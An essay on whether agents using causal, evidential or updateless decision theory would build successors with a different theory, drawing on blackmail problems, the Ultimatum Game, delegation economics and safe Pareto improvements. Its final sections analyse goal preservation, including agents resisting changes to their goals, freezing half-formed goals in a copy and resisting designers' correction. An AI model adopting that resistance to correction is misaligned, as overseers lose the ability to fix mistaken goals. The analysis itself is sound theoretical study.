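In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one contributor points out that under ordinary expected utility theory, an agent should already accept an offer today to become a payer in tomorrow's mugging. The contributor concludes that an agent whose theory endorses itself must be fully updateless. That conclusion is too strong for a parent that already exists. The offer gives the parent a reason to stop reacting in the usual way to what it learns from today on, but no reason to disregard what it learned yesterday, which is why the evidential parent in the bottom row builds a refuser.

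Some philosophers would deny that the parent has any conflict to repair. Under sophisticated choice, the standard theory of planning ahead, an agent predicts what it will later do and plans around that. It knows it will refuse to pay on heads, so it never makes a plan to pay and never breaks one. A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) makes this point. Another commenter replies that such an agent would still rewrite itself into one that pays before the toss if it could. The agent's plans are consistent, but by its own theory it would do better to follow a different one, and a parent that can build a successor can give it that different theory.

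### Evidential Blackmail

In counterfactual mugging, EDT and CDT have the same weakness. Soares and Fallenstein describe another problem, Evidential Blackmail, in which only the evidential agent loses money. They designed it so that the philosopher Ellery Eells's defence of EDT would not apply. Eells argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge will not usually choose acts just because they would be good news.

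An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market, and believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She also predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and she predicts payment, or if there is a scandal and she predicts refusal. In the message, she explains all this without saying which of the two cases holds, and asks for the money.

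An evidential agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A causal agent refuses because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

Now suppose an evidential parent chooses a successor before any message has arrived. The expected losses are:

| Successor | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
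|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | receives the message, pays $100 million | no message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuser | no message, loses nothing | receives the message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

At this point, the parent's choice of successor gives it no evidence about the scandal, which has a 0.4% chance either way. It therefore builds the refuser, and would pay up to $99.6 million to be able to. It would do this even if the researcher had already made her prediction, because building a refuser is evidence that she predicted refusal.

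A successor built to refuse must keep refusing after the message arrives, when refusal looks worst. A payer receives the message only if there is no scandal, while a refuser receives it only if there is one. A successor that still used ordinary EDT would take its own refusal as a sign that it was about to lose $150 million, and would pay because paying would be evidence that there was no scandal. The parent must therefore build a successor that judges refusal as the parent would at the handover, before the message arrives.

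If an evidential parent waits until the message has arrived, it builds a successor that pays, because building one that refuses would then be evidence of the scandal. It therefore has a strong reason to hand over its decisions early, before anyone has sent it selected news.

### What the choice of a successor reveals

Unlike a causal parent, an evidential parent treats the act of building a successor as evidence, including evidence about itself. Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* and the discussion below it show how this can stop a parent from building a successor that would serve it better.

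Demski's example has equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking, and the others lose 1 from it because of the expense. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not. The robots know this, but they haven't seen the list and don't know which type they are. Each robot can use its utility function to evaluate acts, but the part of it that holds its beliefs can't access that function or watch the calculation, so its only evidence about its type is what it does.

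A causal smoke-lover smokes, because smoking adds 10 and has no effect on the hunter. If all smoke-lovers smoked and the others did not, smoking would be a sign of certain destruction, so an evidential smoke-lover would abstain. If smoke-lovers smoked no more often than the others, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, so it would smoke. Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random. Smoke-lovers then settle on smoking slightly more often than chance, at one and a half times the rate of the others. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 0.5 to 0.6. The extra 0.1 chance of destruction lowers its expected utility by 10, which cancels the gain from smoking. Demski adds that updateless reasoning doesn't help, because there is no useful state of greater ignorance from which to choose.

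Smoke-lovers would be better off if a causal agent made the choice. One commenter suggests that robots of both types could build a causal successor that looks up its builder's true utility function. If they all did this, building the successor would give no evidence of a robot's type.

Another participant objects that the robots that dislike smoking would reject the plan. Such a robot evaluates the plan by its own utilities but doesn't know what function the successor will find, so it sees a half chance that the successor will smoke, which it counts as a loss. It would prefer to write the dislike of smoking into the successor directly. But once robots of that type do this, any robot that builds something else reveals that it is a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover would then gain 10 from a successor that smokes, but building one would make it think itself more likely to be on the list. The handover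 is worth making only if it raises that probability by less than 0.1, so the robot faces its original problem again.

Demski concedes that the robots are badly designed, but doesn't think they are unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of the time, or as a model of how little people know about their own values. Not knowing its own values can also hurt a causal agent. Another commenter changes the payoffs so that a smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter will destroy it and loses 90 if not, while the others always lose by smoking. A causal smoke-lover that gives each type a probability of a half values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so it abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it must be on the list. It therefore smokes and gains 10.

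This commenter attributes both failures to the robots' calculation, which allows that they might be either type but uses one type's utilities throughout. A robot that valued each possibility by the utilities it would have in that possibility would learn nothing about its type from the result. If this is right, a parent unsure of its own goals should correct how it evaluates successors before changing its decision theory. A parent that knows its goals doesn't have the problem, since it can't learn anything new about them from its choice.

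An evidential parent also considers everything else it knows, which limits what it can infer from its own choice. In the same discussion, someone describes an agent deciding whether to attempt a mission without first running a calculation that would show whether it will succeed. The agent can't treat the attempt as a sign that the calculation came out well, because it knows it hasn't run the calculation. Similarly, a parent that hands over without checking its successor can't be reassured by the fact that most parents check first.

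### Why an updateless parent would keep its decision theory

An updateless parent already acts as the evidential parent wants its successor to act. It follows the policy that looked best on its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. The parent could itself follow any policy that a successor would follow. So if only behaviour affects the payoff, no successor can score higher than the parent by the parent's own estimate, though one might tie.

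Demski and colleagues call a problem fair when success does not depend on the details of how an agent thinks. A problem that punishes agents for walking east is fair, since an agent can walk another way, but one that punishes agents for being written in C++ is unfair. They prove several versions of the claim that updateless agents have no motive to modify themselves in fair problems, under assumptions related to how far an agent can trust its later self.

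Dai's original formula needs one repair even in fair problems, because an agent using it chooses an output for one input at a time. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must choose twice between a green and a red button. It forgets the first choice before making the second, but someone tells it which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it presses green on the other attempt with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is below a third, and can get stuck with $5. An agent of this kind would gain by building a successor that chooses its whole policy at once, as in Dai's revised version of the theory.

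Unfair problems can give any parent a reason to change. Upsilon, who rewards alphabetical choosers, is an obvious case, but others are harder to judge. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. She must then work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been different, even though it is mathematically impossible for the digit to be different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that her answer may depend on how the agent thinks. Altering the digit in her model of the agent could change the conclusions of one agent but not those of another whose calculations are harder to trace. An updateless parent that expected to meet such a predictor might want a successor that thinks in the way she rewards.

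### When the prior is poor

The more serious objection is that an updateless agent is only as good as its prior. Demski and colleagues say that the prior of any agent with limited computing power is "terrible". Their example is logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its probabilities improve as it runs, but the early ones can be almost anything. An agent that does what it would have committed itself to at that stage is therefore acting on more or less arbitrary probabilities.

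Updateless agents can still learn, even if the objection holds. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives his program an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the program must state the probability of red. It scores better the more probability it gives to the right colour, so the best policy is to report the share of red among the remaining balls. The program begins with 1/2 and, after one red ball, reports 4/9. It acts exactly as if it had updated, because the policy that scores best under its prior responds to the draws.

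Demski and colleagues use a biased coin to show when the prior favours such a policy and when it does not. The agent begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. In one version of the game, the predictor pays on tails according to what the agent would have done on heads after the same practice tosses. If h is the agent's estimate of the probability of heads after watching them, paying is worthwhile when

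(1 − h) × $100 > h × $10

that is, when h is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, h is 11/12, so the agent refuses.

In the other version, the predictor rewards the agent with a probability equal to the agent's probability of giving up the $10, averaged across all the practice results it might have seen. The agent then gives up the $10 even after ten heads, because being willing to do so there raises its chance of a reward in every other case. An updateless agent therefore follows the evidence except where its prior implies that doing so would leave it worse off in other possible situations.

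A poor prior can put those exceptions in the wrong places. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates this with a predictor who returns every week to ask for money because of the same coin toss. The prior still gives tails a half chance, so the updateless agent pays each time. At the stakes above, it would hand over $520 in a year and would still value each payment at $45. If the prior was sensible, an agent could defend this as the cost of a good gamble. But if the "coin" was a mathematical statement that the agent had barely thought about when it formed its prior, the agent is paying to help a version of itself that could never have existed.

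Soto argues that agents face a trade-off. Learning a digit of pi may help an agent in many tasks, but if its choices depend on the digit, it can lose the benefit of having committed earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that an updateless agent never has a reason to avoid information, since it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this but objects that the earlier self has to decide which information may affect its choices, and may decide badly because it knows so little.

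An updateless parent with a poor prior usually sees no reason to build a successor that learns in the ordinary way. Its policy already responds to any evidence that its prior implies is worth responding to, so a successor that also responded to other evidence would look like a mistake to it. An onlooker with better information may see that the parent would gain from being replaced, but the parent can't act on a reason that its prior doesn't support.

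This argument assumes that the parent can work out a complete policy in advance, which no real agent can do. Scott Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) observes that in the simple models, the agent is as powerful at the start as it will ever be, so its later selves can follow a policy it fully understands. An agent that gets better at mathematics has to leave many decisions to a more capable later self. Such a parent does have reason to want a successor that learns, but it must choose one without understanding what that successor will do.

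A parent may also have failed to think of some possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose agents that revise their prior when they become aware of a new possibility, then reassess their commitments using the revised prior. Unlike in ordinary updating, the agent asks what it would have believed at the start if it had thought of the possibility then. A later description of the proposal, in the discussion of Demski's essay, also lets agents revise their prior after reflecting on how they ought to set one.

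A careful updateless parent could try to get the same protection by assigning some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that everything it has thought of is wrong. A reply in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* agrees that this would prevent some bad commitments. But the catch-all does not determine which prior the agent should use after it thinks of a new possibility. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment to an aggressive move against a predictor she assumes to be normal, and later realises that the predictor might be of a kind called "Crazy". She must still decide whether to judge the commitment by her old prior or by a new one that includes this possibility.

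An updateless parent could consistently build an open-minded successor, provided it gave enough weight to its own ignorance and expected the successor's revisions to be improvements, but a parent confident in a bad prior would not build one.

One commenter on Soto's essay suggests a compromise in which an agent learns freely from its own calculations but stays updateless about observations. Such an agent would do badly in muggings based on mathematical facts, but it could build another agent to handle them if it anticipated them. Soto answers that the agent would have to commit to this before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one.

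## Whether others can exploit a successor because of who built it

A successor can follow an excellent decision rule and still get poor terms if other parties treat it differently because of who built it. The second premise of the argument for handing over is that this won't happen. Parents that use causal decision theory are most at risk, because the successors they build ignore correlations that formed before the handover.

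### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe two blackmail problems that differ only in whose code the blackmailer has read. In the simpler one, Counterfactual Blackmail, an honest researcher gets the source code of a wealthy trading agent and can predict it perfectly. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus lies dormant for a day after she releases it, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. She hates risk, so she releases it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

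A causal agent that finds the virus already released would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, the standard view in decision theory is that blackmail is one of the situations in which it would be better to be irrational. A causal parent can accept that view and still protect itself by building a successor that refuses to pay and handing decisions to it before the researcher gets any code. The researcher then reads the successor's code and does not release the virus.

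In Retro Blackmail, the researcher obtains the parent's original code, and the parent then gets a chance to change itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows about this chance and predicts how the parent will use it. If the original code showed that the parent would turn itself into an agent that refuses, she would not release the virus, and the parent would lose nothing.

The causal parent declines the change anyway. The researcher's prediction depends on the old code, and nothing the parent does now can alter that.

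| | She predicts the change and keeps the virus | She predicts no change and releases the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Parent becomes a refuser | $0 | −$150 million |
| Parent stays as it is | $0 | −$100 million |

Let q be the parent's probability that the researcher predicts no change. Becoming a refuser costs the parent q × $50 million on average and gains it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein note that q can consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph. If q is 1, the parent would pay up to $49 million to stop anyone from turning it into a refuser, because it would lose $149 million instead of $150 million.

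The parent would turn down the change even if it were offered before the researcher had the code, because the researcher will study the version without the change. Son-of-CDT has the same weakness.

An evidential parent accepts the change if it doesn't yet know whether the virus is out. Accepting is strong evidence that the researcher predicted acceptance, so the parent expects to lose nothing if it accepts and $100 million if it stays as it is. An LDT parent also accepts, because it regards the agent in the researcher's model as another instance of itself. Retro Blackmail is therefore a problem for causal parents in particular.

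Even a causal parent would build a successor that refuses to pay if it thought the researcher was likely enough to look at the finished successor before acting. Let r be the probability that she looks, and suppose that otherwise she is sure to release the virus. A refuser then loses $150 million with probability 1 − r, while a payer loses $100 million for certain, so the parent builds the refuser if r is above a third. If the researcher's predictions are perfect, she learns nothing by checking, even if she hates risk. She does better if the parent is sure she won't look, because a parent that knew she would look would have a reason to build a refuser.

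The parent also has a causal reason to change if it may be the researcher's simulation. If it is simulated, becoming a refuser saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it is real, the change costs at most $50 million. A parent that cares about the real agent's money will therefore accept the change if it thinks the probability that it is simulated is above a third. In Newcomb's problem, a probability of one in a thousand was enough, so the simulation reply gives less protection against blackmail.

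Others can exploit an agent that follows causal decision theory without threatening it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a single choice in which such an agent loses money on average.

### The Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, a Proposer suggests a way to divide $10 and a Responder accepts or refuses. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. In Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, when both players are evidential decision theorists who know each other to be rational, the Proposer offers $1 and the Responder accepts, since $1 is better than nothing. A causal Responder accepts for the same reason. An LDT Responder can also consider that the Proposer may have predicted its reply before choosing an offer, which gives it a reason to refuse low offers.

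An LDT Responder can get nearly all the money from a causal Proposer. If the Responder predictably refuses anything below $9.99, the Proposer will offer $9.99, because keeping one cent is better than keeping nothing.

In 2018, Yudkowsky discussed this case with Michael Cohen, who doubted that an aligned causal agent would need a different decision theory. Yudkowsky claimed that an LDT agent could take nearly everything from a causal agent and from whatever that agent built. When a causal agent designs its successor, it predicts that the LDT agent will refuse less than $9.99 from any successor. It thinks its own choice has no effect on that refusal, so it builds a successor that offers $9.99.

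Cohen asked whether an agent with no rivals could rewrite itself to be unexploitable before a dangerous opponent came along. Yudkowsky said it could not. The causal agent expects the LDT agent to ignore the attempt and keep refusing. The LDT agent has simulated the causal agent's reasoning and found out how to exploit it, but the causal agent doesn't think it can control that simulation.

This argument works only if the causal parent is almost certain that the LDT agent won't relent. Suppose the parent can build either a successor that offers $9.99 and keeps a cent, or a firm one that never offers more than $5. Let r now be the probability that the LDT agent responds to the successor it actually meets, and so takes $5 from the firm one instead of getting nothing. The firm successor is worth r × $5 to the parent, which is more than one cent if r is above 0.2%, so a parent with even a small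 doubt would build the firm one. To prevent that, the LDT agent would have to demand less. For example, if the parent thought the LDT agent had a 20% chance of relenting, the agent would have to leave the parent more than $1.

Refusing also hurts the LDT agent, which gets nothing whenever it meets a firm successor and sticks to its policy. The policy benefits the agent only if causal parents predict it and nearly always give way. If they commit before predicting it, both sides lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and because each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other's turned out to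 be incompatible, but it might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more.

### Which agents count as a causal agent's "sons"

Cohen also doubted that an LDT agent could define the class of agents it was supposed to exploit. The class can't be every agent that came into existence after some causal agent, because at least one human has already been a causal decision theorist, so the class would include every future agent. Cohen asked whether an LDT agent would get one cent if its human creator had an ancestor who was a causal decision theorist. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, which causal agents tend to converge on, and is as well defined as CDT.

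Cohen replied that the successor "could be literally anything", because what a causal agent builds depends on the adversaries it expects. Before any LDT agent exists, the causal agent can consider every program it might create. If the LDT agent would treat one of them fairly, the causal agent will build that one. Otherwise, the LDT agent must be treating every agent created since the first causal agent unfairly.

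Yudkowsky's definition doesn't settle whether others can exploit a successor because of who built it. If LDT agents recognise a CDT agent's successor by its algorithm, the CDT agent can protect its successor from exploitation by giving it a different algorithm. CDT would recommend doing so, because the choice of algorithm would cause the better treatment. To keep exploiting the successor, an LDT agent has to consider why the CDT agent built the program as well as the program itself.

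An LDT agent could, for example, refuse fair terms to any agent whose builder chose its design to get better terms. This rule wouldn't affect people with causal ancestors, since nobody chose their decision theory with bargaining in mind. But it would apply to another LDT agent whose human designers picked LDT because they had heard that causal agents do badly in the Ultimatum Game. The first agent could make an exception for designers who would have picked LDT anyway, but it would have to know what they would have done if they hadn't heard this.

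An agent could just as easily resolve to refuse fair terms to the successors of LDT agents. It has a reason to single out parents that use causal decision theory, because they can be counted on to give in. An LDT parent takes into account that the other party has predicted its response, so it may build a successor that refuses, and then the other party gains nothing from the threat. Nobody has fully specified LDT, so it is uncertain whether an LDT parent would reliably do this. But if ancestry matters only as evidence about who will give in, it should stop mattering once the other party can see that a particular successor won't.

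Cohen's remaining objection was that the first powerful agent might never face such an opponent because, if nothing limits its power, it will make sure that nobody builds a rival. Cohen admitted that he would be conceding a good deal if his case rested on this. The objection fails if several groups finish powerful agents at about the same time, or if the agent eventually meets powerful agents from elsewhere in the universe.

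Distant agents would first have to learn the parent's original code. An extremely powerful one might work out the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulate history up to the parent's creation. But it would also have to locate itself in the simulated universe, and if some physical events are truly random, the simulation would not produce a single history. A causal parent therefore has more to fear from parties that had early access to its code than from strangers.

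### Hiding the origin

In the same discussion, Linda Linsefors objected that Yudkowsky's argument assumes the LDT agent knows the successor's history. The successor could trick the LDT agent into believing that the successor had always reasoned in an LDT-like way, or just leave the agent unsure where it came from. Linsefors thought the successor would then not be exploitable if it made the right changes to itself.

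Leaving its origin in doubt protects a successor only if it could be mistaken for enough other agents. Suppose an LDT Responder meets Proposers whose origins it can't identify. A fraction c of them were built by causal parents that predicted the Responder's policy, and the rest never offer more than $5. If the Responder accepts $5 from everyone, it gets $5 each time. If it refuses anything below $9.99, only the causal parents' successors offer that much, so it gets c × $9.99 on average. Refusing therefore earns more only if more than about half of the Proposers have causal parents.

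Agents with other origins may expose a successor that hides who built it. If they can prove where they came from, they will do so to avoid a refusal, and any agent that stays silent will look as if a causal parent built it. Hiding therefore works best when nobody can prove their origin. It doesn't work against someone who has the parent's code and can connect it to the successor, as the researcher can in Retro Blackmail. It also wouldn't fool anyone who simulated the parent and watched it plan the disguise.

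### When a delegate changes what others do

Economists have studied a similar question about people who act through managers, lawyers and sales agents. Someone who sends a delegate with irreversible instructions commits to whatever the instructions require. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this idea to Thomas Schelling's work in 1956 and 1960. But the commitment affects other people's behaviour only if they know about the instructions or can infer them.

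*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which everyone knows the delegates' contracts. It shows that, with the right contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium of the game between delegates. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Delegates with visible contracts can therefore secure cooperation that the players could not achieve themselves. But very unequal outcomes can also be Pareto-optimal, so a visible contract doesn't guarantee a delegate good terms.

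Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that contracts outsiders can't see don't work as commitments when two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do its job, and the agent and the person who hires it must have the same preferences over income and effort. The Nash equilibria, in which each player does the best they can given what the others do, then have the same outcomes with delegates as without. Others can't react to instructions they don't see, so each player may as well tell the delegate to do whatever is best against the others' expected behaviour. Katz also found exceptions when the conditions fail.

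*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates the difference with a small ultimatum game. The Proposer can make a low offer, which gives her $5 and the Responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the Responder refuses, both get nothing. Before the game, he may hire a delegate to reply for him. A weak delegate earns its fee by accepting either offer, and a tough delegate by accepting the high offer or refusing the low one. The table assumes that hiring a delegate costs the Responder $1 in all.

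| Who replies for the Responder | Proposer's best offer | Proposer gets | Responder gets after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Responder himself | low | $5 | $1 |
| A delegate known to be weak | low | $5 | $0 |
| A delegate known to be tough | high | $1 | $4 |

Suppose the Proposer can see that she faces a delegate but can't read its contract. If she believes it is tough with probability t, a low offer is worth 5(1 − t) to her and a high offer is worth 1, so she makes the high offer if t is above 4/5. The game then has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the Responder hires a delegate that is very likely to be tough, and the Proposer makes the high offer. In the other, he hires nobody, because he expects her to treat any delegate as probably weak and make the low offer.

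Koçkesen and Ok find the second sort implausible. A weak delegate does only what the Responder would have done himself, so the Responder has no reason to pay for one. A Proposer who sees a delegate should therefore conclude that it is tough. Similarly, nobody would spend resources on a successor that gave way exactly as its parent did. If a handover takes resources, then even a party that can't read the successor's code might expect the successor to stand firm.

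Yudkowsky's LDT agent might draw the same conclusion and still not give way. Suppose everyone knows that the Proposer makes the low offer to every delegate, tough or weak. The Responder would lose $1 by hiring a tough delegate, who would refuse the offer, so he hires nobody and accepts it himself, and the Proposer gets $5. This works only if she really would make the low offer to a tough delegate and get nothing. The economists' results therefore support Cohen if the other party adjusts to the successor it meets, and Yudkowsky if it has a fixed policy towards successors and the parent knows this. We can't infer from these results which policy an LDT agent would adopt, because the players in these games don't simulate each other.

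A delegate's instructions also have to stay the same after others have relied on them. Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody renegotiates once the game has started. In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) studied contracts that players announce publicly but can renegotiate in secret. They found that an announcement can still work as a commitment in some games, depending on how the delegates' actions interact and how directly the other side's actions affect the person who sent the delegate. A parent that can secretly rewrite its successor after others have inspected it faces the same problem. To make the successor's firmness credible, the parent may have to give up the power to rewrite it, even though it might want that power for other reasons.

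### Instructions that both sides can read

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider delegates whose instructions are public and binding and can depend on the other delegate's instructions. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side can tell its delegate to cooperate if the two delegates' instructions are identical and to defect otherwise. If both sides do this, both delegates cooperate, and neither side can gain by changing its own instructions. Even a parent that uses causal decision theory will build a successor like this if it expects the other side to do the same, because its choice of instructions causes the other delegate to cooperate.

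The main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert that contains oil. Each country leaves the decision to a commission, which may demand the desert with military backing or refrain. If both commissions demand it, the countries fight a war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each country gets 1. The countries trust their commissions to play well but can't predict what they will do, and war is possible.

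Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that both countries forbid their commissions to raise an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same choices as before and should make them the same way, but a clash no longer leads to war, and each country actually gets 1 from it. In the original game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in sixteen. The new instructions would therefore raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that is certain to leave every side at least as well off, so the countries needn't know how often their commissions would clash. Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones, because otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed opponent and get 5,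 leaving the other with −5.

A parent can use the same idea to make threats against its successor less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes surrogate goals, which a parent adds to its successor so that others will threaten those goals instead of the original ones. Suppose the successor in Retro Blackmail was also built to dislike some harmless event as much as it dislikes losing $150 million. The researcher would rather threaten to bring about that event, because carrying out the threat would cost her little, while the virus would cost her $150 million. The successor would be as likely to pay as before, so the surrogate goal would not get it better terms. But if the researcher misjudged the successor and had to carry out her threat, no market would crash. This works only if she knows the successor has the surrogate goal.

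### Proving which code one runs

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that sufficiently advanced AIs might verify each other's decision algorithms, for example by checking source code. This could help them make cooperative commitments, but it could also make aggressive ones more credible and therefore more attractive. A successor might need to prove that it won't give in, and so might an LDT agent that insists on $9.99.

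Publishing a program doesn't prove that an agent is running it. To convince agent Y, agent X could watch with Y as a secure recording device is built, so that Y knows nobody has tampered with it and X knows it isn't a bomb. Y would then hand the device to X, the device would record X loading the program, and X would return it. The recording would show Y what X was running at the time, but not who wrote the program or why. A successor could therefore prove what it does now without revealing where it came from.

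The procedure needs Y's help, so Y knows in advance that a proof is coming. If Y is a causal agent and suspects that X wants to prove an unconditional threat, Y can turn itself into an agent that ignores such threats before it hands over the device. X has not yet committed itself, so the change might still influence what X does, and CDT can therefore recommend it. If X expects this, it has less reason to make the threat. But Y has no such opportunity if it can already predict X's policy without a proof, which is the situation Yudkowsky has in mind.

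Even if X proves what it is running, Y may also need to know what X would have done in other circumstances. In the desert example, one country might worry that the other's commission is demanding more because it knows that a clash is now harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, some proposals for safe Pareto improvements require each side to verify exactly how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. The centre plans to investigate whether an AI could avoid this requirement by adopting a surrogate goal and being given full control, since others would then only have to verify the change of goal.

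*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching the game. One example is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Anyone can see whether a successor has broken such a promise, whoever built it and whatever code it runs. But they can see this only after the fact, so the successor still needs some reason to keep its word. Checking also works poorly for a promise to refuse blackmail, because blackmailers who believe the promise never make a demand, and so nobody sees whether the successor would have refused.

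## Whether a copy with another decision theory keeps the same goals

Handing decisions to a copy that gets good terms from everyone is still a mistake if the copy uses its gains for something the parent doesn't want. The argument for handing over therefore has a third premise, that the copy keeps the parent's goals. This premise seems easy to satisfy, because the parent changes only the decision rule. A well-known argument also suggests that the copy would then protect those goals without supervision.

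### Why agents protect their goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses instrumentally convergent goals, which help with almost anything else an agent might want. One common suggestion is preserving one's final goals, the things one values for their own sake. A machine that wants only paperclips expects fewer of them if someone makes it want something else, so it will normally try to prevent the change. Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in 2008. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of it, showing that agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement will not change their utility functions or the rate at which they discount the future.

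*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* works out which agents the argument covers. In its model, each action also sets the agent's next policy, π′, and an agent that protects its goals values an action at

E[u + γ × V_u(π′)]

Here u is the score, between 0 and 1, that the agent's present utility function gives the current step. The discount factor γ is below 1, and V_u(π′) is the same utility function's score for what the new policy will later achieve.

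In the example, a designer wants an agent to win at chess. The agent sends its moves through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it scored the future by whichever utility function it had at the time, it would use the bug, because a score of 1 at every step adds up to 10 with a discount factor γ of 0.9, which is the maximum possible. If it kept its present utility function but assumed that its present policy would keep choosing its moves, it would be indifferent to using the bug and might use it by accident. An agent that follows the formula foresees that its later self would stop trying to win, so it leaves the bug alone. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function.

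*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists three assumptions behind this result: the agent judges future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how changing itself will affect what it does later, and its utility function doesn't itself favour the change. Some common learning methods break these assumptions. Agents that learn without a model of the world don't evaluate future scenarios as the first assumption requires. Q-learning values each act as if the agent will choose optimally ever after, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a change to the agent will make its later choices worse. A learned utility function may also favour changes to the agent.

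### What happens when only the decision theory changes

If the parent changes only the decision theory, the copy has the same utility function, and the chess player's temptation to swap a hard goal for an easy one doesn't arise. But the formula also contains an expectation, E, which rival decision theories calculate differently, so the parent uses both its own goals and its own decision theory to judge the copy. A parent that uses causal decision theory and expects to meet predictors can approve of a successor that uses a different theory, so an agent that protects its goals doesn't have to protect its decision theory.

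A copy with a different decision theory is harder to predict because it may make choices that the parent would not. If the parent assumes that the copy has the same goals and will therefore act as it would, it makes the same mistake as the chess player that assumed its present policy would continue. A proof about the copy's behaviour would let the parent foresee those choices, and a well-founded probability might too, but the parent may have neither.

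If the utility function must not favour the change, the parent must care about what happens in the world and not about how its successor thinks. A parent that wants only paperclips meets this requirement. A parent that also wants to be rational, and believes that only causal decision theorists are, fails it because it would count the new decision theory as a loss however many paperclips the copy made.

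*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* also assumes that what an agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. This is reasonable if nobody outside can inspect the agent, but it fails if a predictor can read the agent's source code. The theorem therefore leaves out the cases that make another decision theory attractive. It also covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, but a blackmailer may decide whether to make a threat based on how the agent would respond, so that response matters even if the threat never comes.

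An agent that others can inspect may have a reason to change its goals. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes itself want to honour contracts so that others will be more willing to deal with it. Similarly, the stranded agent in Parfit's desert could get its lift by giving itself, before the trip, a dislike of breaking promises that outweighs $1,000, instead of adopting a new decision theory. But it would then also pay when its promise had brought it nothing, for instance when the driver would have helped anyway. Adopting a new decision theory can get the agent the same lift without giving it anything new to want, which is one reason to change the theory and leave the goals alone.

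If a parent's utility function is due to change as it learns what it wants, the parent still judges the future by its present function and sees the change as a loss. It will want to change itself so that it stops learning. For the same reason, it would give a copy its present, half-formed goals and no means of improving them. The parent avoids this only if its goal is already something like "whatever I would want after learning more" and the copy inherits both that goal and the ability to pursue it. The problem is worse if the designers gave the parent a mistaken goal, because both the parent and the copy then have reason to resist correction.

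### Goals that refer to the agent itself

The twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma were rivals because each wanted a high payoff for itself. A parent and its copy can also become rivals if their goal is "more wealth for me", because "me" refers to a different agent for each of them.

Suppose the original and its copy have $100 between them, and a dollar buys one paperclip.

| What happens to the $100 | Paperclips | Original's wealth | Copy's wealth |
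|---|---|---|---|
| The original takes it all | 100 | $100 | $0 |
| They split it evenly | 100 | $50 | $50 |
| The copy takes it all | 100 | $0 | $100 |
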